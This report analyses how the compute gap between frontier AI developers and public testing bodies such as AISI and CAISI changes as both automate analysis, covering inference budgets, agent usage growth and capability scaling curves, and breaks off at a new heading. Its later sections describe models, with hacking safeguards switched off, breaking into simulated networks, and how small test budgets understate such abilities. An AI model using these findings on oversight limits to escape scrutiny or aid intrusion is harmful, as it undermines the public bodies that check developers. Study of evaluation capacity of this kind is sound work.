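# Compute asymmetry between AI developers and regulators when both automate their analysis

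## The question and the concepts it needs

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, now use AI systems for much of the analysis their staff used to do, such as testing new models, reading logs, drafting reports and running experiments. The public bodies that examine these companies can use the same kind of systems, but the companies have far more money to run them. This difference is called compute asymmetry. If both sides automate, does the gap in their capacity for analysis narrow or widen?

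Suppose a government agency examines a developer's new model before release, and both use AI agents to look for dangerous behavior. The agency has $30,000 to spend and the developer has $3 million. At $30 a run, the agency gets 1,000 runs and the developer gets 100,000. If the model has a fault that shows up in one run out of ten, both will find it quickly and the developer gains nothing from its extra money. If the fault shows up once in 5,000 runs, the developer should see it about twenty times, while the agency has roughly an 18 percent chance of seeing it at all. The budgets are invented, but they show why a hundredfold difference can matter a great deal or hardly at all, depending on how rare the fault is.

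### What the money buys

The money in this example pays for inference compute, the computing power used to run a model after training. Laws on frontier AI have mostly counted training compute instead. O'Keefe and Frazier, in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, collect several examples, including the EU's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Training compute therefore helps determine which models the rules cover, while inference compute limits how thoroughly anyone can examine those models afterwards.

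Developers measure inference in tokens, the units of text that a model reads or writes. A token is about three-quarters of an English word. A short question and answer takes a few hundred tokens, but an agent, which is a model that uses tools to work through a multi-step task with little human help, takes far more. The agent reads its instructions and writes a command. A computer runs the command and adds the result to a record, which the model rereads before writing the next command. Each repetition adds to the cost, most of which comes from reading.

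A developer's list price is what it charges outside customers to use its models. OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* gives list prices from the summer of 2026 for two models that have since been overtaken by newer ones. GPT-5.6 Terra cost $2 per million tokens read and $12 per million written, and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna cost a tenth as much. An agent run that reads nine million tokens and writes one million would therefore cost $30 on Terra, the figure in the example above, and $3 on Luna. An agency pays roughly these prices. A developer running its own model pays only for the chips, electricity and whatever else it takes to serve the model, so its $3 million would pay for more than 100,000 runs.

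The number of tokens a tester allows also affects what the test finds. Published results on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic fields, typically allow a model about 64,000 tokens per attempt. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) allowed up to five million, nearly eighty times as many, because a model that fails on a small budget may have run out of tokens rather than lacked the ability, and readers can't tell which from the score alone. They compare the usual practice to testing a human expert under severe time pressure. The hundredfold difference between the imaginary agency and developer is thus close to the difference between budgets that real testers already use.

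AI labor is work that AI agents do in place of staff, bought with inference compute. It matters here because a buyer can have as much of it as it can pay for. An agency could run one agent in the morning, a thousand in the afternoon and none the next day, but it can't change its number of staff that quickly. Few people know how to test a frontier model properly, developers want to hire them too, and a government has to vet them before they start. *The AI Adoption Gap* (Vaintrob, 2025) lists scarce technical talent first among the reasons the US government is slow to adopt AI, and its remedies (higher salaries, faster hiring, quicker security clearances) all take time.

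"As much as it can pay for" needs qualifying, because chips can run short and agents still need steering. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that over the previous six months, more than half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. An agency with plenty of tokens but nobody to direct the agents would accomplish little. Still, money is the main limit on AI labor, which it never quite was on expert staff, and both opposing views below start from that fact.

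### The work on each side

The automated work that matters here is developers' analysis of their own models, their compliance with rules, and their research. Developers also automate many things that regulators don't need to care about.

Analysis covers tests for dangerous capabilities, red-teaming (attacking one's own model to find its weaknesses) and reviewing logs of what AI agents did. The regulator responds by testing the same model independently, because otherwise its only evidence about the model would be the developer's own account.

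O'Keefe and Frazier expect large savings in compliance. They forecast that agents will run the evaluations that a law requires, compile transparency reports, disclose incidents, keep up with changes in the law and even correspond with the regulator. They acknowledge that some of the burden will stay. If a rule makes a developer wait six months before distributing a model's weights, AI labor can't shorten the wait. But office work of this general sort is already moving to agents. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that the company's average lawyer now generates more than 85 percent of their output tokens in Codex, its agent product. The regulator, in turn, has to read what developers send, compare it with the evidence, follow up on incidents and answer questions. O'Keefe and Frazier think a regulator's own AI systems could reply to requests for guidance almost instantly, and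 they argue that automated compliance works best when the regulator automates too.

Research means the work that goes into the next model. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", a system that people can give clearly specified research tasks, including ones that would take an experienced researcher several days. People there still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue. In response, the agency has to keep its own knowledge current by building new tests as models become too capable for the old ones and by working out what the next generation might be able to do. The study by McFadyen and colleagues is an example of this work, and most of its authors work at a government institute. Falling behind on research is easy to miss, because a developer can get further ahead while following every rule and filing every form.

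### The public bodies and their powers

That government institute is the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a research directorate inside a government department. It dates from 2023 and tests frontier models before their release. Its US counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small division of the Commerce Department that assesses the safety of new models. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act. This report refers to all three as regulators, although only the AI Office is one in the strict sense. Under the Act, the Commission can demand information from developers, evaluate their models itself, and fine them.

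AISI has no such powers. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, states that "AISI is not a regulator". It calls the institute's work invaluable but notes that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to a model before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the public assessment of a model's safety differs from the company's. This weakness became visible in September 2026, when the White House reportedly asked the leading developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). Access resumed after 17 days. Until then, AISI could not test the withheld models, however much inference it could pay for.

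CAISI also depends on cooperation. The White House finalized a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not released the text as of September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the center has no permanent leader, has about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and has stopped publishing its research. The center is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in line with a September 2026 executive order that told departments to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). Most writing about the center calls it CAISI. In June a House committee advanced a bill to put the center into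 law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

An agency needs both legal power and a computing budget, and it can have one without the other. The AI Office can insist on examining a model, but it needs staff and inference compute to do so well. AISI has shown that it can examine models well, but it can examine only those that developers agree to share.

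### Two views of automation

The hopeful view starts from the shortage of experts. Agencies have always had fewer of them than the firms they oversee, and the shortage is worse in AI because the firms pay much better. AI labor removes much of that constraint. A team of thirty that could once test a handful of behaviors by hand can now use agents to test thousands, and doing so keeps getting cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) finds that the cost of a given level of benchmark performance has been falling five- to tenfold a year. On this view, an agency needs to spend only enough to answer the questions the public has a stake in, even if developers spend more, and that amount is falling. Vaintrob describes a broader version of this hope, in which advanced AI makes government as a whole more competent. One of her examples is standards bodies testing new systems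 rapidly.

The worried view is that the shortage of experts was protecting the agencies. When people did the analysis, even a rich developer could hire only so many experts, and some of them preferred public service. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with drawing top technical talent into government at lower salaries than the private sector offers, which means that a sense of mission was making up part of the difference in pay. But a sense of mission doesn't reduce an agency's bill for tokens. A developer could give an agency free inference, but the agency would then depend on the firm it examines for its capacity. So once AI agents do the analysis, the two sides compete on budget instead of staff, and the developers' budgets are much larger. Developers also get the newest models first and run them at cost.

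Vaintrob also comes close to the worried view. She expects the gap between government and the private sector to widen, since firms get early access to the best models, market pressure forces them to adapt, and success with AI makes further success easier. But her argument is about the speed of adoption, which is a different problem from the size of the budget. Better procurement, more technical staff and modern computer systems would help a slow adopter, but an agency that adopted every new tool on the day it came out could still be outspent a hundred to one.

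### Absolute and relative capacity

The two views partly concern different quantities. For example, a woman walks at 5 kilometers an hour and her neighbor cycles at 15. She then buys a bicycle and travels at 15, while he buys a car and travels at 90. Her speed has tripled, which is a gain in absolute capacity, but it has fallen from a third of his speed to a sixth.

Which comparison matters depends on the errand. If she wants to reach a shop before it closes, the bicycle may well get her there, and the neighbor's car doesn't matter. If they both want the last loaf on the shelf, she was better off when she walked and he cycled.

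One can measure relative capacity as a ratio or as a difference, and a gap can narrow by one measure while widening by the other. If the neighbor had bought a moped that does 40 kilometers per hour, her speed would have risen from a third of his to three-eighths, but the difference between their speeds would have grown from 10 kilometers per hour to 25. Anyone who reports that a gap is closing or widening has to say which measure they mean.

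An agency's absolute capacity is how much analytic work it can do compared with what it could do before, and its relative capacity is how that work compares with the developer's. Finding out whether a particular model can talk a novice through making a pathogen depends mostly on absolute capacity. The developer's spending doesn't change how much work the question takes, so an agency that can run a good test can answer it. Relative capacity matters much more for catching a rare fault that the developer has already found and doesn't want to disclose, and for keeping up with reports that the developer's agents can write faster than anyone at the agency can read them.

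## How much AI labor each side buys

The agency with $30,000 and the developer with $3 million were hypothetical, and real budgets are only partly public. OpenAI has published how much inference its researchers use. The British and American governments publish how much they give their testing institutes, but none of the three agencies seems to publish what it spends on inference. These figures are not enough to calculate the gap, but they allow a cautious estimate of its minimum size.

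### What developers use

The median researcher at OpenAI used $14 of inference a day in late March 2026, according to the investor Tomasz Tunguz. OpenAI reported in September that by mid-August the median had passed $600 and the 90th percentile had passed $7,000. It published newer figures in November. *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (The Rundown AI, 2026) gives the October median as $2,400, and *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) puts top researchers at $23,000, presumably the 90th percentile.

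| 2026 | Median researcher, per day | Top researchers, per day | Agent-workdays per human workday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late March | $14 | – | below 1 |
| Mid-August | over $600 | over $7,000 | 3.1 |
| October | $2,400 | $23,000 | 5.7 |

The dollar figures are based on list prices for tokens, which are higher than what OpenAI itself paid. At the summer prices for GPT-5.6 Terra, $2,400 per researcher per working day buys eighty of the ten-million-token runs in the earlier example.

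OpenAI's term "researcher" covers anyone in its research organization, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects, and the counts leave out some of their usage. The September report is "unusually granular", as Fortune (2026) put it, but it is self-reported by OpenAI.

Until June, OpenAI's agents ran for fewer hours in total than its researchers worked. By October, they averaged 5.7 agent-workdays (eight hours of an agent running) per researcher. The Rundown AI describes this as an elevenfold rise, which implies a starting point of about half an agent-workday. At the busiest point of an average day, more than two-thirds of researchers had at least four agents running at once.

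Between mid-August and October, the median researcher's spending quadrupled, while average running time less than doubled. Comparing a median with an average is rough, but it suggests that each hour of agent time used more tokens, or more expensive ones. The fourfold rise in spending is probably an overestimate of how much more work OpenAI got done, especially since agents still fail at many of the longer tasks researchers give them.

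OpenAI also asked 101 people how much of their team they would give up for three months of access to frontier agents, and the median answer was 40 percent. Taken literally, this implies that six people with agents are worth ten without, so the agents add two-thirds of a person's work for each person who stays. If each person's agents run for 5.7 workdays a day, it takes between eight and nine agent-workdays to replace one human workday. This is only a rough guide, because people answer hypothetical questions carelessly and colleagues aren't interchangeable, but it is a reason not to count an agent-workday as a day of expert labor.

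Emberson, writing for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates how fast usage is growing in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. He uses breakpoint fits, which let the growth rate change at some date, and the monthly doubling describes the recent period. The published figures are consistent with this. They rise from $14 in late March to $600 in mid-August, a doubling about every 26 days, and then to $2,400 by October, a doubling every month.

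A separate measure gives a similar result. OpenAI found that the median researcher's output tokens grew 56-fold from November to the following June, doubling about every five weeks. Use in its legal department, whose work is closer to what a regulator receives, grew 13-fold over the same period, doubling about every two months.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of its research AI performs, how well people oversee the agents, and where the computing power goes. Its model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February, meaning it did most of a task from a broad instruction under human supervision. This percentage weights tasks by the human time they take and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. It measures how far the work has moved to AI,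 but it can't be converted into dollars or tokens per researcher.

Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure from July to September 2026 at just under $10 billion. That is a rate of close to $40 billion a year, compared with $433 million in 2023. The total includes training new models and serving customers as well as anything Anthropic's own staff do with agents.

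Google doesn't appear to have published a figure comparable to OpenAI's. The nearest substitute is Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), which explains how Epoch estimates the computing power that five developers, including Google DeepMind, use for research and for inference. Epoch counts what each developer uses rather than what it owns, since some rent most of their chips. These outside estimates cover whole companies and don't isolate the analysis that a regulator would want to match.

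Better access for evaluators doesn't necessarily produce better public numbers. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, with the company's cooperation. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. This is a sensible commercial reason that also applies to detailed figures on internal inference, so agencies and the public may have to keep relying on whatever developers choose to release.

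### What the agencies have

AISI is part of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which allocated it £66 million for the financial year ending in March 2026 (about $89 million at an assumed $1.35 to the pound). In its accounts for that year, DSIT reports that the institute has more than 100 technical staff, has tested over 30 advanced models and has access agreements with the major developers.

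CAISI has a much smaller budget than AISI. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose budget for the 2026 fiscal year is $1.85 billion. Federal Budget IQ quotes the statement that accompanied the spending bill, which directs at least $55 million to NIST's research and measurement work on AI, with "up to $10,000,000" of it to expand that work through CAISI. CAISI could receive less, but the full $10 million would be between an eighth and a ninth of AISI's budget, which fits the ratio that ABC News reported. CAISI doesn't seem to publish its staff numbers. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a House hearing in January that the center "can certainly benefit from more resources", according to FedScoop (2026).

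The EU AI Office's spending on inference is even harder to estimate, because the office isn't a separate agency with its own accounts and the Commission doesn't seem to publish the figure. The ratios below therefore leave it out.

Neither the British nor the American figure separates inference from salaries, rent, research grants and other costs, so AISI could be spending £1 million or £20 million a year on tokens. An agency may also have computing power that its budget doesn't show, such as time on a public supercomputer like Isambard-AI, which DSIT launched at the University of Bristol in July 2025.

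### A bounded estimate

One side does not publish its inference figures, so the safest approach is to choose assumptions that make the gap look small. If the gap is still large, the missing figures can only widen it.

On the developer's side, OpenAI's October median of $2,400 a day comes to $600,000 per researcher over a working year of 250 days, or $600 million for every 1,000 researchers. The 1,000 is only a convenient unit, and the ratios below double if a developer has 2,000 researchers.

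Suppose the agency spends its entire budget on inference and nothing on people. No agency could work this way, but this assumption gives the most inference it could buy.

| Agency | Yearly budget | Developer's inference as a multiple of the agency's, if all the budget buys inference | The same, if a tenth does |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | £66 million (about $89 million) | 7 | 67 |
| CAISI | up to $10 million | 60 | 600 |
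| EU AI Office | no separate figure | – | – |

AISI's whole budget would buy as much inference as about 150 median OpenAI researchers use, and CAISI's would buy enough for 17. OpenAI's top researchers each use $23,000 of inference a day, so CAISI's budget wouldn't cover a year of inference for two of them.

The $600 million figure is low because the heaviest users use far more than the median. If $23,000 a day is the 90th percentile, 100 of the 1,000 researchers use at least that much and another 400 use at least the median of $2,400. Together they use at least $3.26 million a day, or $815 million a year, even if the other 500 use nothing. The 90th percentile is needed to show this because multiplying a median by a headcount can overstate the total. The median alone guarantees only $300 million a year, since the researchers below it might use almost nothing. The $600 million also leaves out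 everyone who works outside the research organization.

Using list prices doesn't inflate the ratios either, as long as they compare work rather than money. Suppose inference costs OpenAI a third of its list price. The $600 million of tokens would then cost it $200 million, a little over twice AISI's budget. But AISI pays roughly the list price, so OpenAI would still have about seven times as many tokens as AISI could buy.

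The estimate's weak point is that it compares figures from different periods. AISI's is for the year to March 2026, CAISI's is for the year to September, and the developer's is for October. In late March, the median researcher used $14 a day, so 1,000 of them would have used $3.5 million a year. AISI's budget was 25 times that and CAISI's nearly three times, so on the assumptions used here, either agency could have outspent 1,000 median researchers in the spring. If usage grew steadily from March to August, the researchers' annual rate of spending passed CAISI's whole budget in early May and AISI's in late July. It probably passed both somewhat earlier, because the median doesn't reflect how much the heaviest users spend.

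New budgets may be larger, but to restore even last summer's parity, AISI's would have to be seven times larger and CAISI's sixty times larger, assuming each spent its whole budget on inference and OpenAI grew no further.

### The gap in four different ratios

The estimate compares the total inference an agency buys with the total researchers use. Other possible comparisons include staff, spending per analyst and growth rates, and the results differ so much that someone could pick a ratio to support almost any view.

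The gap in staff is modest. A thousand researchers outnumber AISI's hundred or so technical staff by ten to one, and most of the researchers are building models, which AISI doesn't do. Agents add 5.7 workdays per researcher each day, so the researchers and their agents together put in 6,700 workdays a day. That is 67 times what AISI's staff would put in without agents. If AISI's staff used agents as much as OpenAI's researchers do, the ratio would stay at ten to one. Automation could therefore leave relative capacity unchanged, but only if the agency can afford to use as many agents per person.

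At October's rate, AISI could just about match the developer's spending per person. Giving 100 technical staff $2,400 of inference each per working day would cost $60 million a year, two-thirds of AISI's budget, leaving about $29 million for salaries, offices and everything else. This supports the hopeful view, because a small agency doesn't need a developer's budget to equip each of its people as well as the developer does. But if the rate doubled again, the cost would rise to $120 million, more than AISI's entire budget.

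If AISI instead spent a tenth of its budget on inference, each technical employee would have about $356 a day. That is a seventh of OpenAI's median in October and roughly what that median was in late July, so the sevenfold gap is equivalent to a lag of less than three months. The lag would stay that short only if AISI's spending also started doubling every month.

Spending per analyst is also a flawed measure because an agency can raise it by employing fewer analysts. An office of five people with $3 million for inference would spend as much per person as OpenAI's median researcher, but it could still examine very little.

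Total computing budgets show the widest gap, but most of Anthropic's spending has little to do with analysis. The company spends nearly $40 billion a year, about 450 times AISI's budget and 4,000 times CAISI's. That figure includes inference for customer requests such as planning a holiday, which doesn't make the company any better at finding faults in its models or arguing with a regulator.

A fairer comparison would count only what a developer spends on safety and compliance. No developer seems to publish that figure for inference, but there is one for computing power as a whole. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that in the week of July 13–20, safety work took about 6 percent of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development, and AI-driven research took about 12 percent. If a quarter of Anthropic's $40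 billion goes to research and development, which is a guess, safety work gets $600 million a year and AI-driven research gets $1.2 billion. The safety figure would be about seven times AISI's whole budget, and Anthropic would pay its own costs for that computing power, not list prices.

The same 6 percent can produce the opposite result when applied to the $600 million of agent use by OpenAI's researchers, because safety work then gets only $36 million. AISI's whole budget is two and a half times that amount, though a tenth of its budget would still leave AISI behind by four to one. The results differ so much because the Anthropic figure includes everything that safety researchers do with chips, such as training experimental models, while the OpenAI figure includes only the agents that researchers use in their daily work. To compare itself with a developer, an agency would need to know how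 much inference the developer uses to examine its own models, and that number isn't public.

A low share of computing power doesn't necessarily mean that a company is neglecting safety. Anthropic pointed out that safety research usually needs much less computing power than training a frontier model, so the share doesn't measure the company's total effort on safety, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. That's reasonable, but it also means that the share could rise a long way before it interfered with training.

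Developers can also move computing power between uses quickly. In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and the computing power going to training experiments with models of that class fell by 59 percent in a week. Researchers moved work to other models, and the increase there offset about 85 percent of the decline. Developers could probably redirect inference just as quickly. If a regulator questioned a safety claim, a developer could devote a great deal of inference to it within days, regardless of how much it normally uses for safety. An agency that had already committed its budget for the year couldn't do the same. For routine testing, the regulator's computing power is therefore best compared with what the developer normally uses for safety, but in a dispute the better comparison is closer to the developer's total computing power.

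All of these comparisons set an agency against a single developer, which makes the agency look better resourced than it is. Epoch AI's estimates cover five frontier developers. If AISI divided its budget equally among them, it would have about $18 million for each, and 1,000 OpenAI researchers would use about 34 times as much inference as AISI could buy to examine OpenAI. For CAISI, the multiple would be 300. An agency could narrow the gap somewhat by reusing tests, since a test built for one developer's model will often work on another's.

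Agent use by OpenAI's researchers has been doubling monthly, while legislatures set agency budgets once a year and seldom double them. But the researchers were taking up a new tool and started from almost no use, and that growth rate can't last. After six more doublings from October, agent use by 1,000 researchers would cost $38 billion a year at list price, about what Anthropic now spends on all its compute and infrastructure. OpenAI pays less than list price and its computing budget is growing, so the doubling could continue somewhat longer than six months, but not for years.

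Once adoption is complete, researchers' use of agents can't grow much faster than the computing power available to them, unless they take compute from other uses. Epoch AI estimates that spending on compute is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, or doubling every six to eight months. The world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, faster than spending at either company. An agency could plan for these rates much more easily than for a monthly doubling, but it would still be very unusual for a government to approve a budget that tripled every year.

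## What more inference compute buys on analytic tasks

In the imaginary example at the start, the developer's hundredfold budget mattered only if the fault was rare. An agent with a hundred times as many tokens does far better on some real analytic tasks but reaches the same answer on others. In 2026, several groups measured how much the extra tokens help, and AISI did much of that work.

### How to read a capability curve

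A capability curve plots a model's measured performance against the inference compute it may use. The compute axis is nearly always logarithmic, so the distance from 1 million tokens to 10 million is the same as the distance from 10 million to 100 million. If the curve is a straight line, each of these steps adds the same amount of performance but takes ten times as much compute as the one before.

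*Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports on hacking tests that AISI ran with Irregular, a security company. Each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to a model's success rate. In the paper's example, a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time with 2 million tokens might succeed 30 percent of the time with 50 million. That is 4.6 doublings, so each adds a little over five points, though each also requires as many extra tokens as the entire previous budget. At that rate, a hundredfold increase in the budget would add about 36 points.

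A success rate can't rise forever, so the line has to bend somewhere. *EdgeBench* (2026) follows agents for up to 12 hours on 134 tasks and finds that their average progress traces an S-shape when time is on a logarithmic axis:

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β)

Here S_max is the highest score the agent can reach, t_mid is the time it takes to reach half that score, and β sets how steep the middle of the curve is. Suppose β is 1 and compute affects the score as time does. An agency that uses a tenth of t_mid gets 9 percent of the maximum score, and a developer that uses a hundred times as much gets 91 percent. If the agency instead uses ten times t_mid, it gets 91 percent and the developer gets 99.9. The same hundredfold gap produces a difference of 82 points in the first case and 9 in the second because the agency starts at a different point on the curve.

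The smooth curve for a whole benchmark also hides abrupt changes in performance on single tasks. Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues, in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, find that a model tends to need a similar number of tokens each time it solves a given task, and nearly always fails with fewer. The average over many tasks rises smoothly because each increase in the token budget lets the model solve a few more of them. But a regulator often wants to know about one particular task, such as breaking into a certain kind of network, and the success rate on that task may rise sharply around a certain budget.

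### One long run or many short ones

An agency with 30 million tokens can give them all to one agent or give thirty agents 1 million each. In one long run (serial use), the agent has room to explore, notice its mistakes and fix them. Many short runs (parallel use) give the agency more chances to succeed. If each run independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p at 5 percent, thirty runs give a 79 percent chance.

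If a task needs more tokens than a single run is allowed, p is zero and more runs won't help. AISI's test The Last Ones simulates an attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model finished it on a budget below 30 million tokens. An agency that made a thousand runs of 10 million tokens each would have used more than 300 times that many tokens and concluded that models couldn't do it.

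Another weakness of parallel use is that somebody has to recognize the successful run. This is easy in hacking, where the agent either gets the secret file or doesn't. Without an automatic check, an evaluator might take a majority vote or have another model score the answers. A 2024 study by Bradley Brown and colleagues, cited in METR's (2026) review of capability metrics, found that these methods stop improving after several hundred attempts. The opening example used a parallel search for a rare fault and assumed that the agency would recognize the fault.

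Long agent runs eventually lose their advantage over repeated fresh starts. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tracks four agent systems from 100,000 to 100 million tokens and compares their progress with what fresh starts would give, using Elo ratings, the scale used to rank chess players. The best of ten independent attempts should beat a single attempt ten times out of eleven, a difference of 400 Elo points, so fresh starts gain 400 points for every tenfold increase in tokens. The long runs gained more than that at first, but later they improved no faster than fresh starts would have. An evaluator with a very large budget therefore shouldn't put all of it into one run.

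### AISI's study of seven benchmarks

The broadest evidence comes from a June 2026 study by McFadyen and colleagues. They ran six models, three generations each from Anthropic and OpenAI, on five benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. They also included AISI's existing results on two hacking benchmarks, which covered ten and five models respectively. The 12 models in the study date from April 2025 to April 2026.

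Every model ran in the same simple setup. When an agent's record grew too long for the model to read at once, the software replaced the older part with a summary. Agents could submit up to 999 answers in a run, but the run ended early if they kept repeating themselves. Each model made five runs per task under each of two conditions. In one, the software reported whether each answer was correct, and the run stopped after a correct one. In the other, the software confirmed only that each answer had been saved. The hacking benchmarks used only the condition with feedback.

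| Benchmark | Kind of work | Tasks | Usual budget, tokens | Cap in the study, tokens | Gain beyond usual budget, points | Gain per doubling, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | Command-line tasks | 86 | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 100 | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 3.5 |
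| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 1.9 |
| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.03 |
| Cyber CTFs | Short hacking challenges | 71 | – | 50 million | – | – |
| The Last Ones | Simulated network attack | 1, in 32 steps | – | 100 million | – | – |

The last column, which is not from the study, divides each gain by the number of doublings between the usual budget and the cap. TerminalBench gained 1.3 points, but the cap was only about a third higher than its usual budget. Per doubling, it was rising nearly as fast as FrontierMath. SWE-Bench Pro scores had almost stopped rising. Its usual budget is already large, and most of the benefit comes at smaller budgets. According to AISI, performance on the two software benchmarks rose by about 25 percent between 1 million and 10 million tokens. The FrontierMath figure is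 the least reliable in the table because it rests on twelve problems and the models differed widely.

McFadyen and colleagues counted a curve as flat if its slope near the token cap implied that ten times as many tokens would add less than one point. By that standard, all six models on TerminalBench and all ten on the short hacking challenges were still improving when they reached the cap. On The Last Ones, three of the five models were still improving. The oldest had stalled early in the attack, while the newest, Anthropic's Mythos Preview, had leveled off after completing most of the steps.

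HealthBench was the exception. All six models stopped improving within the usual 16,000 tokens and gained almost nothing from the remaining 9.98 million. On this benchmark, an agent replies to a medical conversation, and another model grades the reply against criteria that doctors wrote. The agent can't test its reply by running it, as it can with code. The result may also reflect a weak grader or a setup that doesn't suit the task, according to the study.

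Feedback mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam, where attempts after the first added 25 points if the model learned whether it was right and 9 if it didn't. The gains on SWE-Bench Pro were 16 points with feedback and 13 without, and feedback made no statistically significant difference on the other three benchmarks. Such feedback is realistic for hacking, since an attacker can see whether a break-in worked, but much less so for open-ended expert questions.

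Even the results without feedback are somewhat generous, because they count each run's best answer rather than its last. Scoring the first or last answer instead lowered results on most benchmarks, with the largest drop on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. Splitting the same tokens among ten HealthBench runs and counting the best raised the share of above-median answers from 50 to 78 percent. So the models could produce better medical answers but couldn't identify them. A small pilot suggested that another model could pick out many of the good answers on some benchmarks.

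A determined developer could probably get more from the same tokens than the study found, because its methods were deliberately simple and weren't tailored to each benchmark.

### Longer tasks and larger budgets

Small token budgets have been most misleading in tests of hacking. In its work with Irregular, AISI found that models solved about 8 percent of its tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. A tester who stopped at 10 million, already more than most benchmarks allow, would have recorded those tasks as beyond the models' ability.

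The effect on time horizons was larger. AISI defines a model's time horizon as how long a skilled human would take on hacking tasks that the model completes 80 percent of the time. The best models it tested had a horizon of roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. Older models gained less from the same increase.

Newer models make better use of large budgets, so the budget also affects how fast progress appears to be. Among models released over the previous year, the frontier trend was about 60 percent steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. AISI had earlier estimated that time horizons were doubling every 4.7 months, based on the small budget and a longer period. If that trend were 60 percent steeper, they would double about every three months. If both rates held for another year, the difference between the two measurements would grow from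 sevenfold to about twentyfold. An agency that kept its test budget fixed would fall further behind every year, and its own results would not show it.

AISI also compared the time a task takes a skilled person with the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve it. Across 78 of its own hacking tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, tokens rose with human time as a power law, with a fitted exponent of about 0.7 to 1.0. At 1.0, a task that takes a person ten times as long needs ten times as many tokens, and at 0.7 it needs about five times as many.

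This rule is useful for planning a test but is only a rough guide, because individual tasks vary a lot around the trend and AISI has checked it in only two fields. AISI also gives round figures that don't fit the rule: thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week of work. That is a thousandfold increase from a minute to an hour, when even an exponent of 1.0 would give only a sixtyfold one. The fitted exponent may be the better guide for short tasks. For long ones, AISI mentions a test by Epoch AI in which a model used up to a billion tokens on what would have been weeks of an engineer's work, which is more than the exponent would suggest. An agency budgeting for tests of that length could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

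The power law also describes the minimum number of tokens a task needs, not what extra tokens will achieve. If tokens were the only obstacle, twenty times as many should have lengthened the time horizon at least twentyfold, but it rose sevenfold. Models fail some long tasks because they aren't good enough, and more tokens don't fix that. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that a bigger job takes an agent more tokens just as it takes a person more hours, so the agent's cost can stay at the same fraction of the human cost. On this view, paying more for a longer task isn't buying better performance with compute. That's a fair correction for anyone tracking AI progress, but it doesn't help an evaluator whose run stops halfway through the job.

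A newer model can succeed at tasks that an older model can't complete even with more tokens. Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated network, is better defended than The Last Ones, and its designers planted no route in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models, with their safeguards against hacking switched off, broke in on every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) estimates that GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run used about $50 of compute, but adds that a setup error gave the model a head start.

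Developers get the newest models first, so an agency often has to do its own analysis with an older one. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, by the AI-risk nonprofit MIRI, estimates that making up for a tenfold cut in training compute takes about 25 times as much inference. It also finds that, for models from every period, performance levels off past some number of tokens. An agency with an older model would need many more tokens than the developer to do equally good work, and on the hardest tasks it might not match the developer however many tokens it used.

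### Comparing agents with people at the same cost

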